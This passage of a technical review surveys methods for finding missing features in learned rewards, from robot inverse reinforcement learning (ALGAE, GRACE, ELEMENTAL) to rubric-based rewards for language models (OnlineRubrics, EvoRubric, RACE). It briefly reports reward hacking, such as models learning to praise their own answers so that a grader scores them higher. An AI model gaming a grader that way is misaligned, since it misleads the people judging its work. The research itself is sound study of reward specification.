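ALGAE reappears as a baseline in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the October 2026 paper on FLEX. The grid is now 9 by 9, with 17 states per trajectory and 12,870 shortest paths from corner to corner. In one version the agent must avoid a hot stove and kettle, and a fridge is irrelevant. The researchers built seven scenarios that need different combinations of three repairs: adding a feature, generalising one (from "stove" to "heat source") and removing one. Over five seeds the average scores were:

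| Repair needed | ALGAE | FLEX |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Remove and generalise | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.99 |

ALGAE can only add features, so it was bound to do badly on some rows, but its score of 0.59 for "add and remove" is more surprising. In the kitchen version of that scenario, the reward starts with features for the goal and the fridge but lacks the stove. Adding the stove would have given ALGAE the same three features it starts with in the "remove" scenario, where it scored 0.95. The lower score suggests that it often added something else. An irrelevant feature in the starting set may do more harm by interfering with the search for the missing feature than by distorting the final reward.

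The perfect score for adding a feature may not be a replication of the 2024 maze results, because the FLEX paper's version of ALGAE may also have used the person's typed correction. The main text says it did, but according to the appendix, the implementation and prompts "exactly follow" the original, which had no such input. If GPT-4o was given the sentence "Don't burn yourself on the stove", it could have identified the stove without comparing trajectories.

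The FLEX researchers also compared the methods on three sequences of five corrections to a simulated arm. One was the sequence with the bowl, laptop and phone. In the other two, the arm carried a lit candle near tissues and paper towels, or a bowling ball near a wineglass and a plate. FLEX learned the preference after one or two corrections, and its score did not drop afterwards. ALGAE and the other baselines got worse with more corrections, because they collected irrelevant features and fitted each new scene at the expense of earlier ones. The same happened when the researchers replayed real people's corrections together with demonstrations recorded on a physical arm.

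Twelve people who used the systems rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. Their ratings for ease of use and collaboration did not differ significantly. They watched the motions in simulation, partly because some of the baselines moved the arm erratically. All of this evidence comes from using ALGAE with a person in the loop over several rounds. It shows that a method needs some way to discard old features, but not how often the contrastive query alone goes wrong.

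### Starting with no features at all

In *ELEMENTAL*, Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024) objected that Peng and colleagues, in testing ALGAE, supplied all but one or two of the true features, wrote a special prompt for each domain, and used only simple tasks with fewer than five steps. The claim about steps is wrong for the maze and arm tasks, which have nine and 21 states respectively. The other two objections are fair. An engineer who already has every feature but one is in a much better position than one starting a new task.

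In ELEMENTAL, a vision-language model (which accepts images as well as text) is given the simulator's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration. For a walking robot, the pictures are superimposed into one image. For a robot arm, robotics experts pick four key frames. The model writes a complete set of features, and inverse reinforcement learning fits their weights and trains a policy. The model then revises the features after receiving the feature counts of the demonstration and of the learned behaviour. On standard simulated robot tasks, Chen and colleagues report 42.3 per cent better task success than earlier methods, and 41.3 per cent better generalisation on altered versions of the tasks.

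The feedback in this loop is worse at detecting missing features than ALGAE's. It consists of counts for features the model has already written, and a proper fit would make those counts match. In ELEMENTAL they usually won't match exactly, because Chen and colleagues rescale the weights after every update so that their absolute values sum to 1. Any remaining difference may come from that rescaling or from unfinished training as easily as from a missing feature. Like ALGAE, ELEMENTAL also depends on what the code can read. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey that covers ELEMENTAL, warns that a reward written as a program can be precise and still misaligned when the available variables leave out something important.

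### GRACE: evolving the whole reward as a program

GRACE, which Sapora and colleagues developed at Apple and presented at ICLR 2026, evolves a complete reward function in Python as follows:

1. A language model reads some expert trajectories and writes a first population of reward functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number.
2. GRACE scores every function by how well it separates expert states from *negative* states, which at first come from an agent that acts at random.
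3. It picks a function, favouring those with good scores, and sends its code back to the language model with examples of states that it misjudged and the rewards it gave them. The model writes a corrected version, and GRACE keeps the best functions for the next round. The published settings are a population of 20 and 100 rounds.
4. An agent trains for a limited time on the best reward found so far. The states it visits join the negatives, and the search resumes.

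The score in step 2, called the *fitness*, comes from an earlier method named adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL):

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_negative[log(1 − D(s))]

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

D(s) acts as the probability that a state came from the expert, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. If π is 0.5 everywhere, a reward of 2 for expert states and −2 for negative states gives D values of 0.94 and 0.21, and a fitness of about −0.3. Swapping the two rewards lowers the fitness to about −4.3. GRACE picks functions to rewrite with a probability proportional to exp(f), where f is the fitness, so it would pick the correct function about 55 times as often as the swapped one.

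Step 4 has the same purpose as the alternative in ALGAE's prompt. An agent trained on a faulty reward finds the behaviour that the reward wrongly favours. Once that behaviour is among the negatives, a function that rewards it loses fitness. The language model then receives the wrongly rewarded states alongside the code that rewarded them. This feedback is more specific than a pair of whole trajectories because it identifies the states that the current reward gets wrong.

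The largest set of tests used BabyAI, a family of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues ran 20 tasks, three of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen them in public code. They compared GRACE with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), in which a neural network learns to tell the expert from the agent while the agent learns to fool it. They also trained an agent on the true reward. Some of the success rates are:

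| Task | Training on the true reward | GRACE, 8 expert trajectories | GAIL, 2,000 expert trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| SortColors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

On OpenDoorLoc, agents trained with GRACE's reward do better than agents trained with the true reward, because the true reward is given only on success. The programs GRACE generates also reward getting closer to the goal, which speeds up learning. The advantage therefore comes from a better training signal, not a more accurate description of the task. The SortColors result can't be used to judge the learned reward, since the agent failed even with the correct one.

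With eight trajectories, GAIL scored close to 0 on most tasks, so GRACE does need less data than GAIL. But part of GRACE's advantage may come from cleaner input rather than from writing the reward as code. Its programs read a grid of integers that directly encode each object's type and colour, while the GAIL baseline used a small vision-language model that processed images of the grid.

### A perfect fit with something still missing

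OpenMatchingDoor, one of the three invented tasks, is the most relevant to missing features. A room holds one key and several doors in different colours, and the agent must open the door that matches the key. On data not used in the search, GRACE's rewards for this and all the other BabyAI tasks ranked every expert state above every negative state. But an agent trained on GRACE's reward for OpenMatchingDoor succeeded 35 per cent of the time, less than half as often as one trained on the true reward.

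The choice of negatives is a plausible cause. For BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues skipped step 4 after finding it unnecessary for recovering the best reward, so all the negatives came from a randomly initialised agent. Suppose that agent almost never opens a door. A reward that pays for opening *any* door then separates the two groups perfectly, and nothing in the data calls for a feature that compares the colours of key and door. An agent trained on that reward would soon open wrong doors and supply the missing negatives. (Poor guidance on the way to the door could also explain the low score, and the published results don't settle which it was.)

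Sapora and colleagues describe two failures that amount to missing features, though they don't use that term. In OpenTwoDoors, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. In SortColors, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where the balls landed. The researchers say that adding a relevant negative trajectory, or treating everything the trained agent does as negative, easily fixes both errors. Both fixes work by comparing the demonstration with a better alternative.

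The Android experiments used an even easier set of negatives. GRACE had to learn rewards for setting a timer and for starting and pausing a stopwatch in a clock app, using 8 to 12 demonstrations of each task. The negatives were about 800 trajectories from other apps, such as the calculator and calendar, and many of them could be ruled out by checking which app was open. GRACE again separated the held-out data perfectly. The published timer program gives its full reward as soon as the right digits are entered, whether or not the timer is running. That may or may not be what the person wanted, but anyone who reads Python can see this behavior in the code, whereas they would have had to discover it by experiment if the reward were a neural network.

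Sapora and colleagues did not test GRACE on a reward with one feature deliberately removed. They measured whether the finished program trains a good agent, which it can do even if it omits a feature that rarely matters in the test tasks. ALGAE's tests do measure whether the method finds a missing feature, but they give it most of the answer in advance. A combined experiment would delete a known line from a working reward program and count how often the search restores it, once with random negatives and once with negatives from an agent trained on the damaged reward.

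### When the state is a long list of numbers

GRACE used fresh negatives in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to hop, walk or run. For each task, it went through ten rounds of negatives and made about 2,000 calls to a language model over the whole search, whereas ALGAE needs two calls for each feature it adds. GRACE's returns came close to those from the true reward, with 2,143 against 2,212 on Hopper and 5,707 against 6,239 on Ant.

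GRACE did less well on Humanoid, the most complicated body. It reached 5,809 with GPT-4o, while GAIL and AIRL reached 6,521 and 6,512 with 200 expert trajectories. GAIL with only 10 trajectories reached 4,772, so GRACE was still the better choice when data was scarce. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model could not interpret such long arrays of numbers as text. The model had written its own code to summarise how the expert and negative states differed, with means, percentiles and effect sizes for every number in the state. Such summaries worked for the simpler bodies, which supports the earlier suggestion of giving ALGAE a table of measurements instead of raw coordinates, but they were evidently not enough for Humanoid.

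A stronger language model might interpret the numbers better, but there is little evidence on this. Sapora and colleagues repeated the MuJoCo tasks with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model specialised in code, and got 5,921 on Humanoid and similar returns elsewhere, with differences no larger than the variation between seeds. The FLEX experiments of October 2026 still used GPT-4o for both ALGAE and FLEX. Nobody appears to have rerun ALGAE with a 2026 language model, so the arm scores of 0.53 to 0.93 show what a 2024 model could do.

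## Finding missing criteria in rewards for language models

When a program can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can use the check itself as the reward for training a language model. No program can check whether medical advice is sound or an essay well organised. For such tasks many developers now use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, often written for one particular prompt. A second language model, the *grader*, reads a response and marks each criterion 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, turn the marks f and the weights w into a reward:

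R = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria with negative weights penalise mistakes. Apart from the division, this is the linear reward from the robot case, with features that can only be 0 or 1. A criterion that matters to the model's users but that nobody wrote down is therefore a missing feature.

In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses both score 9 out of 9. One adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which is accurate but irrelevant.

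Equal scores matter because of the training algorithm. Most of the methods below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to the same prompt and converts each reward into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the group consists of the two limewater responses, both advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Suppose a new criterion awards 3 points for saying that the test is specific. The scores become 12/12 and 9/12, and the advantages become +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the criterion were worth 1 point, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. When the responses score the same on every other criterion, a trivial criterion can therefore affect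 the update as much as an important one.

A criterion needs no code, since the grader reads it as a sentence. This saves the second of ALGAE's two queries, but graders make mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues tested several language models on responses that people had marked criterion by criterion. The average AUC was 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on expert ones. (AUC is the chance that the grader ranks a criterion that was met above one that wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5.)

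### Two responses and no demonstration

In ALGAE, a person produced one of the two trajectories, so the prompt labels that one as correct. With rubrics, models usually write both responses, so comparing them shows how they differ but not which is better.

In their OnlineRubrics method, Rezaei and colleagues prompt for properties that make one response better than the other, and state that one comes from a trained model and the other from a baseline. The trained model's response may well be the worse one, since training can teach a model to exploit gaps in the rubric. For example, in earlier work on rubric training, models learned to praise their own answers with sentences like "The following advice is the most relevant", which often convinced the grader.

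The language model that writes the new criteria therefore has to both find a difference and judge whether it is an improvement. Human preferences enter only through the existing rubric and what that model learned about good answers in training. The limewater example shows how this can go wrong. Rezaei and colleagues present "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable quality that the rubric overlooks. But the statement is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Nothing in the pair of responses would correct the error, and a criterion that rewarded the statement would teach the error to the model being trained.

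### How OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues developed the method at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and published it in October 2025. For each prompt in a training batch, it works as follows:

1. The current model writes responses, and so does a *control* model. The control is either the model as it was before this training began (the reference policy) or the model from the previous step.
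2. An extractor, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares eight pairs, each with one response from either model. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive whole-number weights. Every criterion has to rest on something in one of the two responses, and the prompt also asks for signs that a response is gaming the rubric. If nothing is missing, the extractor can return an empty list.
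3. A further query merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the current model's responses on the old and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the model.

Step 2 can return an empty list, which ALGAE's prompts don't allow. However, no later step tests whether a new criterion is correct, and the prompt in step 3 forbids removing any criterion that isn't redundant. The published algorithm also starts each update with an empty list of new criteria, so a criterion lasts for one update unless the extractor finds it again.

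### What the error bound covers

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far missing criteria can push training off course. Suppose the true reward U is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter. The rubric contains some of them (weights w_E, marks f_E) and lacks the others (weights w_I, marks f_I):

U = w_E·f_E + w_I·f_I

R = w_E·f_E

Let s stand for the gradient of the log-probability of a response, which is the direction in which the model's parameters have to move to make that response more likely. The update under the true reward follows g_U = E[s·U], and the actual update follows g_R = E[s·R]. The bound is

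‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √E[‖s‖²] · ‖w_I‖₁

where ‖w_I‖₁ is the sum of the missing weights, all taken as positive numbers.

The difference between the two gradients is E[s·Y], with Y = w_I·f_I. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most √E[‖s‖²] times √E[Y²]. The binary marks supply the rest. Each missing criterion contributes either nothing or exactly its weight, so Y can never be larger in size than the weights added together. With missing weights of 3 and −2, for instance, Y can be 0, 3, −2 or 1, and the bound uses 5. If the grader gave marks from 0 to 10, the bound would have to be ten times as large. (The printed proof has equals signs in two places where only "at most" holds, but the result stands.)

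The bound is also loose. Because s averages to zero, subtracting a constant from Y changes nothing, and a quantity that stays between −2 and 3, for example, has a standard deviation of at most 2.5. The factor ‖w_I‖₁ can be halved in every case. If every current response meets a missing criterion, that criterion has no effect on the gradient, but the bound still includes its full weight. Such a criterion corresponds to a robot feature on which the model and the demonstrations agree.

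Adding a criterion lowers the bound by its full weight only if the criterion is one of the true ones and has the right weight, because the proposition assumes that everything already in the rubric is correct. If the extractor adds a false criterion with a weight of 4, the bound rises by 4, because the true reward has no such term. Adding a true criterion helps only if its assigned weight is between zero and twice its true weight. For example, if the true weight is 3, leaving the criterion out gives an error of 3, while adding it with a weight of 5 reduces the error to 2 and adding it with a weight of 7 increases it to 4.

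When a robot learns a reward, it fits the feature weights to demonstrations, which can shrink the weight of a bad feature. In OnlineRubrics, the extractor instead sets each new criterion's weight from its estimate of how important the criterion is relative to the existing ones, and the reward uses that weight without refitting it to data.

### Results with human rubrics as the starting point

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,500 general prompts and 1,864 prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. People had written all the starting rubrics, with an average of 10.4 criteria per general prompt and 18.0 per expert prompt. Some of the results are:

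| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics and criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Human rubrics and pairs, reference policy as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
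| Human rubrics and pairs, previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model picks the better of two responses, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The paper's text reports an AlpacaEval win rate of 55.0 for the reference-policy version, but its results table lists 54.0 for that version and 55.0 for the other.

Criteria from pairs did better than the human rubrics alone on all four measures. On AlpacaEval, the gain was 7.6 to 8.6 points in raw win rate but 2.4 to 3.5 points in length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Training on the human rubrics had raised the raw win rate by 16.4 points without changing the length-controlled rate, so a good part of the raw gains probably comes from longer answers.

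Rezaei and colleagues drew the single responses from the reference policy, so the extractor was never given responses that showed what training had changed. Pairs could therefore have scored higher than single responses because of the contrast, or just because they included newer responses.

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of comparing answers. In its method, RLCE, a frozen copy of the model writes tests that favour one candidate answer over another. The paper compares this with writing tests for each answer on its own. On PrefEval, which measures whether a model respects a preference the user mentioned earlier in the conversation, the paired version scored 77.77 per cent and the single-answer version 68.51. On IntentQA, a set of questions about why people in videos act as they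 do, the scores were 59.61 and 56.61. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the single-answer version also used a different rule for turning tests into rewards. Still, the results of both papers agree in direction.

The two control models in OnlineRubrics gave similar results. This is a little surprising because the model from the previous step is nearly the same as the current one, so most differences between their responses come from random sampling. Evidently, random differences are enough to suggest useful criteria, and the extractor doesn't need responses that show how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

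Unlike ALGAE's tests, none of these experiments directly measures whether the method finds a criterion known to be missing. Researchers could test this by deleting one of the human criteria and counting how often the extractor restores it. The new criteria that Rezaei and colleagues describe are often general. Common themes were practicality, organisation, evidence and resistance to gaming, which a writer could have listed for almost any prompt.

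### Which criteria later methods keep

DR Tulu, a November 2025 project on training models for long research tasks, also changes its rubrics during training. According to *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it uses an external language model to write criteria from the current responses and maintains a pool of these criteria throughout training.

Changing the criteria doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Guan and colleagues built a baseline on the same plan, with a separate, untrained rubric writer the same size as the model being trained. Over five benchmarks, it averaged 53.19 with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 52.90 for fixed rubrics, and 59.07 against 59.05 with a 14-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues ran DR Tulu's reward method on four tests of social understanding and also found it about level with fixed rubrics (56.12 against 56.45 on PrefEval). Neither comparison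 used the research tasks DR Tulu was designed for, and a larger rubric writer might have done better.

EvoRubric, from May 2026, trains one model to write both the responses and the criteria. For each prompt the model writes eight responses, reads them side by side and proposes four sets of criteria for qualities that the existing rubric misses. The criteria then pass through three filters:

- **Validity.** A frozen copy of the initial model rejects criteria that contain errors, demand something the prompt doesn't support or repeat an existing criterion.
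- **Separation.** The grader scores all eight responses on each remaining criterion. Criteria that give every response the same score earn the rubric writer no credit.
- **Agreement.** The method correlates the responses' scores under one set of criteria with their average scores under the other sets. Only the set with the highest correlation adds criteria to a memory, which holds up to ten per prompt.

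A criterion leaves the memory once every response satisfies it, or when the memory is full and it is the oldest criterion there. The original rubric stays fixed.

EvoRubric averaged 56.28 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 61.13 with a 14-billion-parameter model, beating the strongest comparison method by 3.09 and 2.06 points. The smaller model's largest gain was on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where the score rose from 39.53 to 45.13. On LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, the gain over fixed rubrics was only 0.80 points, about the size of the variation between training runs.

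The agreement filter is a substitute for knowing which response is better, and it favours conventional criteria. Suppose only one of the four sets includes a criterion about a dangerous drug interaction. The scores under that set will differ from the others, and the criterion is unlikely to enter the memory. If all four sets share a mistake, their scores will agree and the mistake passes the filter. ALGAE has a similar weakness with unusual preferences.

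Retiring satisfied criteria is also risky. A criterion that every response meets gives GRPO no learning signal, but it may be the only thing that penalises a return to the old behaviour. If a criterion requiring a safety warning is retired and the model later starts leaving the warning out, the rubric writer has to discover the criterion again, unless the fixed rubric contains it.

### Testing a criterion on responses written for the purpose

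Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, put each proposed criterion through a test of its own. Their method needs no responses from a model in training. It starts with an empty rubric, and a language model proposes one criterion at a time or splits an existing one. For a candidate c, the method creates two pairs of responses:

1. A language model writes a response that meets c and everything already in the rubric, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer meets c.
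2. A language model writes the best response it can that does not meet c, then edits it so that it does.

Another query compares the two versions in each pair, and c is added to the rubric only if the version that meets it wins both times. With robots, minimal edits like these would be better for confirming a feature than for finding one.

The second pair is meant to catch unnecessary criteria. Suppose the prompt asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the candidate criterion requires checking the options in at least two steps. In the first pair, removing both steps leaves only the answer "(C)", so the version with the steps wins. The second pair starts from a response that solves the problem in one step, by noting that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that step in two doesn't improve the response, so the criterion fails.

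Yang and colleagues also tested whether a language model can spot a bad criterion just by reading it. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from public benchmarks and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash pick the better version of each rubric. On HealthBench, it was right 40 per cent of the time when it read the rubrics and 91 per cent when it compared responses written to fit them. On ResearchQA, the figures were 38 and 73 per cent. Both reading scores are below chance, so the harmful additions mostly looked like improvements. This is a reason to be cautious about any filter that judges a criterion mainly by its wording.

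Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics by using them to pick the better of two responses in nine test sets. The average accuracy was 79.24 per cent, compared with 76.01 for the best earlier method and 71.07 for rubrics from a single prompt. Accuracy was 76.11 with only the first pair and 77.25 with only the second, so the gain over the best earlier method depends mostly on the second pair.

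Models trained on the rubrics improved less evenly. With Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 38.54, against 35.73 for the next best rubrics. With Qwen3-4B, the two rates were nearly equal, at 43.95 and 43.86. Yang and colleagues weighted all criteria equally in the accuracy tests, so the results do not show whether a language model can choose weights well. They also acknowledge that the comparison step may misjudge responses that a language model cannot verify, such as complex code.

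### When the old rubric decides which response is better

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced RACE. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who developed ELEMENTAL.) A single model again writes both responses and rubrics, but RACE trains it to write rubrics only on prompts where the current rubric no longer separates differing responses. If a group of eight responses gets nearly equal scores despite differences in wording or meaning, RACE stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Once enough groups have scores that are both high and nearly equal, training switches from writing responses to writing rubrics.

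The rubric writer then proposes eight new rubrics for each stored prompt. A frozen judge model scores the two stored responses under each of them, and m is the score of the stored winner minus the score of the stored loser. The reward for a new rubric is

m_new / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1

Suppose the old scores were 0.82 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives 0.90 and 0.70 earns the full reward of 1, and one that gives 0.70 and 0.90 earns −1.

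So the old rubric determines which response counts as better, even where it scored the two almost equally. This makes RACE a poor tool for finding features that reverse a ranking, which are an important kind of missing feature. The coffee robot needs one, for example. RACE would penalise a rubric that reversed the order of two responses, even if the reversal was justified. It is better suited to strengthening distinctions that the old rubric already makes weakly. The stored order was seldom close to arbitrary, though: only about 5 per cent of pairs in the sample that Chen and colleagues examined had an old margin below 0.025.

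In RACE, the model writes a new rubric for each prompt rather than keeping a list of criteria, so a type of criterion persists only if training has made the model likely to write it. The trained model averaged 73.0 over eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, which alternates between responses and rubrics on a fixed schedule. When Chen and colleagues trained the rubric writer on pairs chosen uniformly instead of the stored failures, the average fell to 71.4.

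Their measurements also show that when a rubric fails to distinguish between responses, it is usually because they all meet nearly all of its criteria. In 24.5 per cent of groups all the responses received exactly the same score, and in 95.5 per cent of those groups every response scored at least 0.8. Either the rubric didn't measure the remaining differences between these responses, or those differences didn't matter.

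High accuracy at picking good responses does not guarantee that a reward will work well in training. One comparison method, a conventional reward model that returns a single number without any criteria, scored 86.4 on RewardBench2, a test of picking good responses, while RACE's rubrics scored 49.2. Yet training on that reward model gave an average of 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, the lowest of all the methods. Tien and colleagues found the same mismatch with robots. Accuracy figures like those for Rubrics on Trial therefore need to be checked with a training run.

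RLCE, the method of Ong and colleagues, decides between answers without relying on an old rubric. If one answer takes "Nice job" as praise and another takes it as sarcasm, a test might check whether the speaker's tone matches the words. A frozen copy of the initial model writes tests in favour of each answer and checks them against the recording or conversation, not against the answers. An answer's score is

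(share of the tests for it that hold) − (share of the tests against it that hold)

and the answer with the highest score earns the reward. RLCE discards the tests after use and writes new ones as the model's answers change.

On PrefEval this gave 75.38 per cent over three training runs, nearly 19 points above the best comparison method, which used fixed rubrics. On MOSEI, where the task is to judge a speaker's sentiment, 65 to 85 per cent of the variation in RLCE's rewards lay between correct and incorrect answers. For fixed rubrics and DR Tulu's evolving ones, only 30 to 36 per cent did, so most of the variation in their rewards was unrelated to correctness. RLCE's approach works when the input contains evidence of which answer is better, such as a preference the user has stated in the conversation. A request for a short story usually contains no such evidence.

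### Criteria that contradict each other

Adding criteria to a rubric can also introduce conflicts between them. Rezaei and colleagues publish the criteria that OnlineRubrics produced for a question about an economical chemical synthesis. One criterion awards 3 points for being concise and giving only the necessary steps. Another awards 3 points for presenting at least one alternative route, and two more award 2 points each, one for a purification strategy and one for advice on scaling up. If adding an alternative route makes a response too long to count as concise, the response gains 3 points for the route but loses the 3 points for concision.

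With a full contradiction, the two criteria cancel exactly. If one criterion has the mark f, its opposite has the mark 1 − f, and with equal weights they contribute

w·f + w·(1 − f) = w

to every response. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the pair has no effect on training, even if one of the two criteria was the missing one. With weights of 5 and 3 the sum is 3 + 2f, which means that the stronger criterion still counts, but with a weight of 2 instead of 5.

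Two criteria can contradict each other even when each is right about the pair of responses it came from. If the longer response is better in one pair because it explains more, and the shorter one is better in another because the longer one rambles, the extractor writes one criterion for detail and one for brevity. The reader probably wants a middle length, or detail only where it is relevant. A feature that only rewards more or less of something cannot represent a preference for the middle, as with the person who always chose a nearness of 2. Replacing both criteria with one that states the acceptable range would fix this, but deleting either one would not.

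Of the filters described above, a separation test doesn't catch such pairs, because each criterion taken alone distinguishes the responses. Merging duplicates doesn't catch them either, since opposites are not duplicates. *Rubrics on Trial* guards against them by requiring the response written to test a new criterion to also meet every criterion already in the rubric, and no response can meet both a criterion and its opposite. Criteria that are in tension but not opposites can still get in, because a skilful response may satisfy both.

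For other methods, an engineer could compare the grader's marks on different criteria over a few dozen varied responses. If the marks on two criteria have a strong negative correlation, the pair is worth examining before both go into the same reward.

### Working backwards from the trained model

The methods described so far are meant to complete the rubric before or during training. *IR3*, from February 2026, is applied after training. It infers an implicit reward by contrasting the trained policy with its baseline, then splits that reward into interpretable features so that an engineer can look for unwanted ones.

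A standard result explains why such a contrast carries information about the reward. Training of this kind usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the baseline policy π₀, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for a prompt x is then

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

which is the maximum-entropy model with the baseline's probabilities built in. Solving for the reward gives

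R(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If β is 0.1 and training has multiplied the probability of one response relative to another by 20, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30. Real training stops short of the best policy, so the inferred reward approximates whatever the model was optimised for.

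*IR3* reports a correlation of 0.89 between the reconstructed rewards and the ground-truth rewards. Calculating this correlation requires knowing the true reward, as in ALGAE's simulated tests. A correlation of 0.89 is high, but it means that the reconstruction accounts for only about 79 per cent of the variation in the true reward, and an unwanted feature could be part of the rest. If self-praise accounted for 10 per cent of the variation and were unrelated to everything else, a reconstruction that missed it but got the rest right would still have a correlation of 0.95. The overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that the method finds any particular feature.

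The method also reveals a missing criterion only indirectly. It can expose features that the trained model has come to favour, such as length or self-praise, but a criterion absent from the reward leaves no weight to find. An engineer who sees that the model favours self-praise still has to work out which criterion would have made it worthless, such as one that checks whether the advice answers the question.

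## Features that are known but poorly demonstrated

A contrastive query looks for a quantity outside the feature set, so it cannot help when the coffee robot's reward already includes distance to the laptop but the demonstrator passed the laptop at a different distance every time. ALGAE's prompt for the arm excludes laptop distance, the right answer, because it asks for a feature that is not on the list. The derivative test also finds nothing, because fitting gives laptop distance whatever weight makes its average count match the demonstrations. That weight will be small, and it is unclear whether the person wants it to be.

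Divided attention is one reason a feature that matters can be weakly demonstrated. Another, given by Merker and colleagues, is that the scene may never require the demonstrator to account for it, for example because the obstacle sits at the edge of the workspace.

### Why the data cannot separate indifference from inattention

Bobu and colleagues' test for gaps used a single rationality β for the whole demonstration. Merker and colleagues give every feature its own:

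p(τ) = exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …) / Z

Here θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ, which is never negative, is how reliably the demonstrations reflect that. The two appear only as a product, so the demonstrations can at best determine that product. For example, θᵢ = 2 with βᵢ = 0.1 predicts the same trajectories as θᵢ = 0.2 with βᵢ = 1. If the product is zero, the person may be indifferent to the feature (θᵢ = 0) or may not have attended to it (βᵢ = 0), in which case every value of θᵢ fits equally well.

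Ordinary fitting sets every β to the same value, so it treats a demonstrator's inattention to a feature as not caring about it. This can change what the robot does. In the earlier example with three routes, the robot moved the cup over the laptop with a clearance weight of 0.2, but would have moved it around the laptop with a weight of 2. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

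Separating the two numbers requires changing the person's attention without changing what they want. Telling them which feature to think about should do this. If they then keep a steady distance from the laptop, they cared about it all along, and if the distances still vary widely, they probably don't care about it.

### Reading attention from variance

The robot must first identify which feature to mention. In Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), Merker and colleagues turn the earlier quick check on how much a feature varies into a statistical test. ASQ computes the sample variance of each feature's count across the demonstrations, using one less than the number of demonstrations as the divisor.

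A feature's variance means little by itself because it depends on the feature's units and on how much the scene lets the feature vary. ASQ therefore compares it with two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attend to the feature and one for those who don't. To build these distributions, the researchers simulated a demonstrator for each of the 16 possible sets of attended features, given four features in total, with β = 80 on the features in the set and 0 on the rest. They generated 20 demonstrations per set, repeatedly drew 10 of them and recorded each feature's variance. These variances roughly followed chi-squared distributions, a standard family for sample variances.

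ASQ then scores every possible set N of neglected features with Bayes' rule:

P(N | variances) ∝ P(N) × the product over all features of P(varianceᵢ | neglected or attended)

The following example is invented. Five demonstrations give the values below, and simulation has supplied the average variance for each case.

| Feature | Values in five demonstrations | Variance | Average if attended | Average if neglected | Odds |
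|---|---|---|---|---|---|
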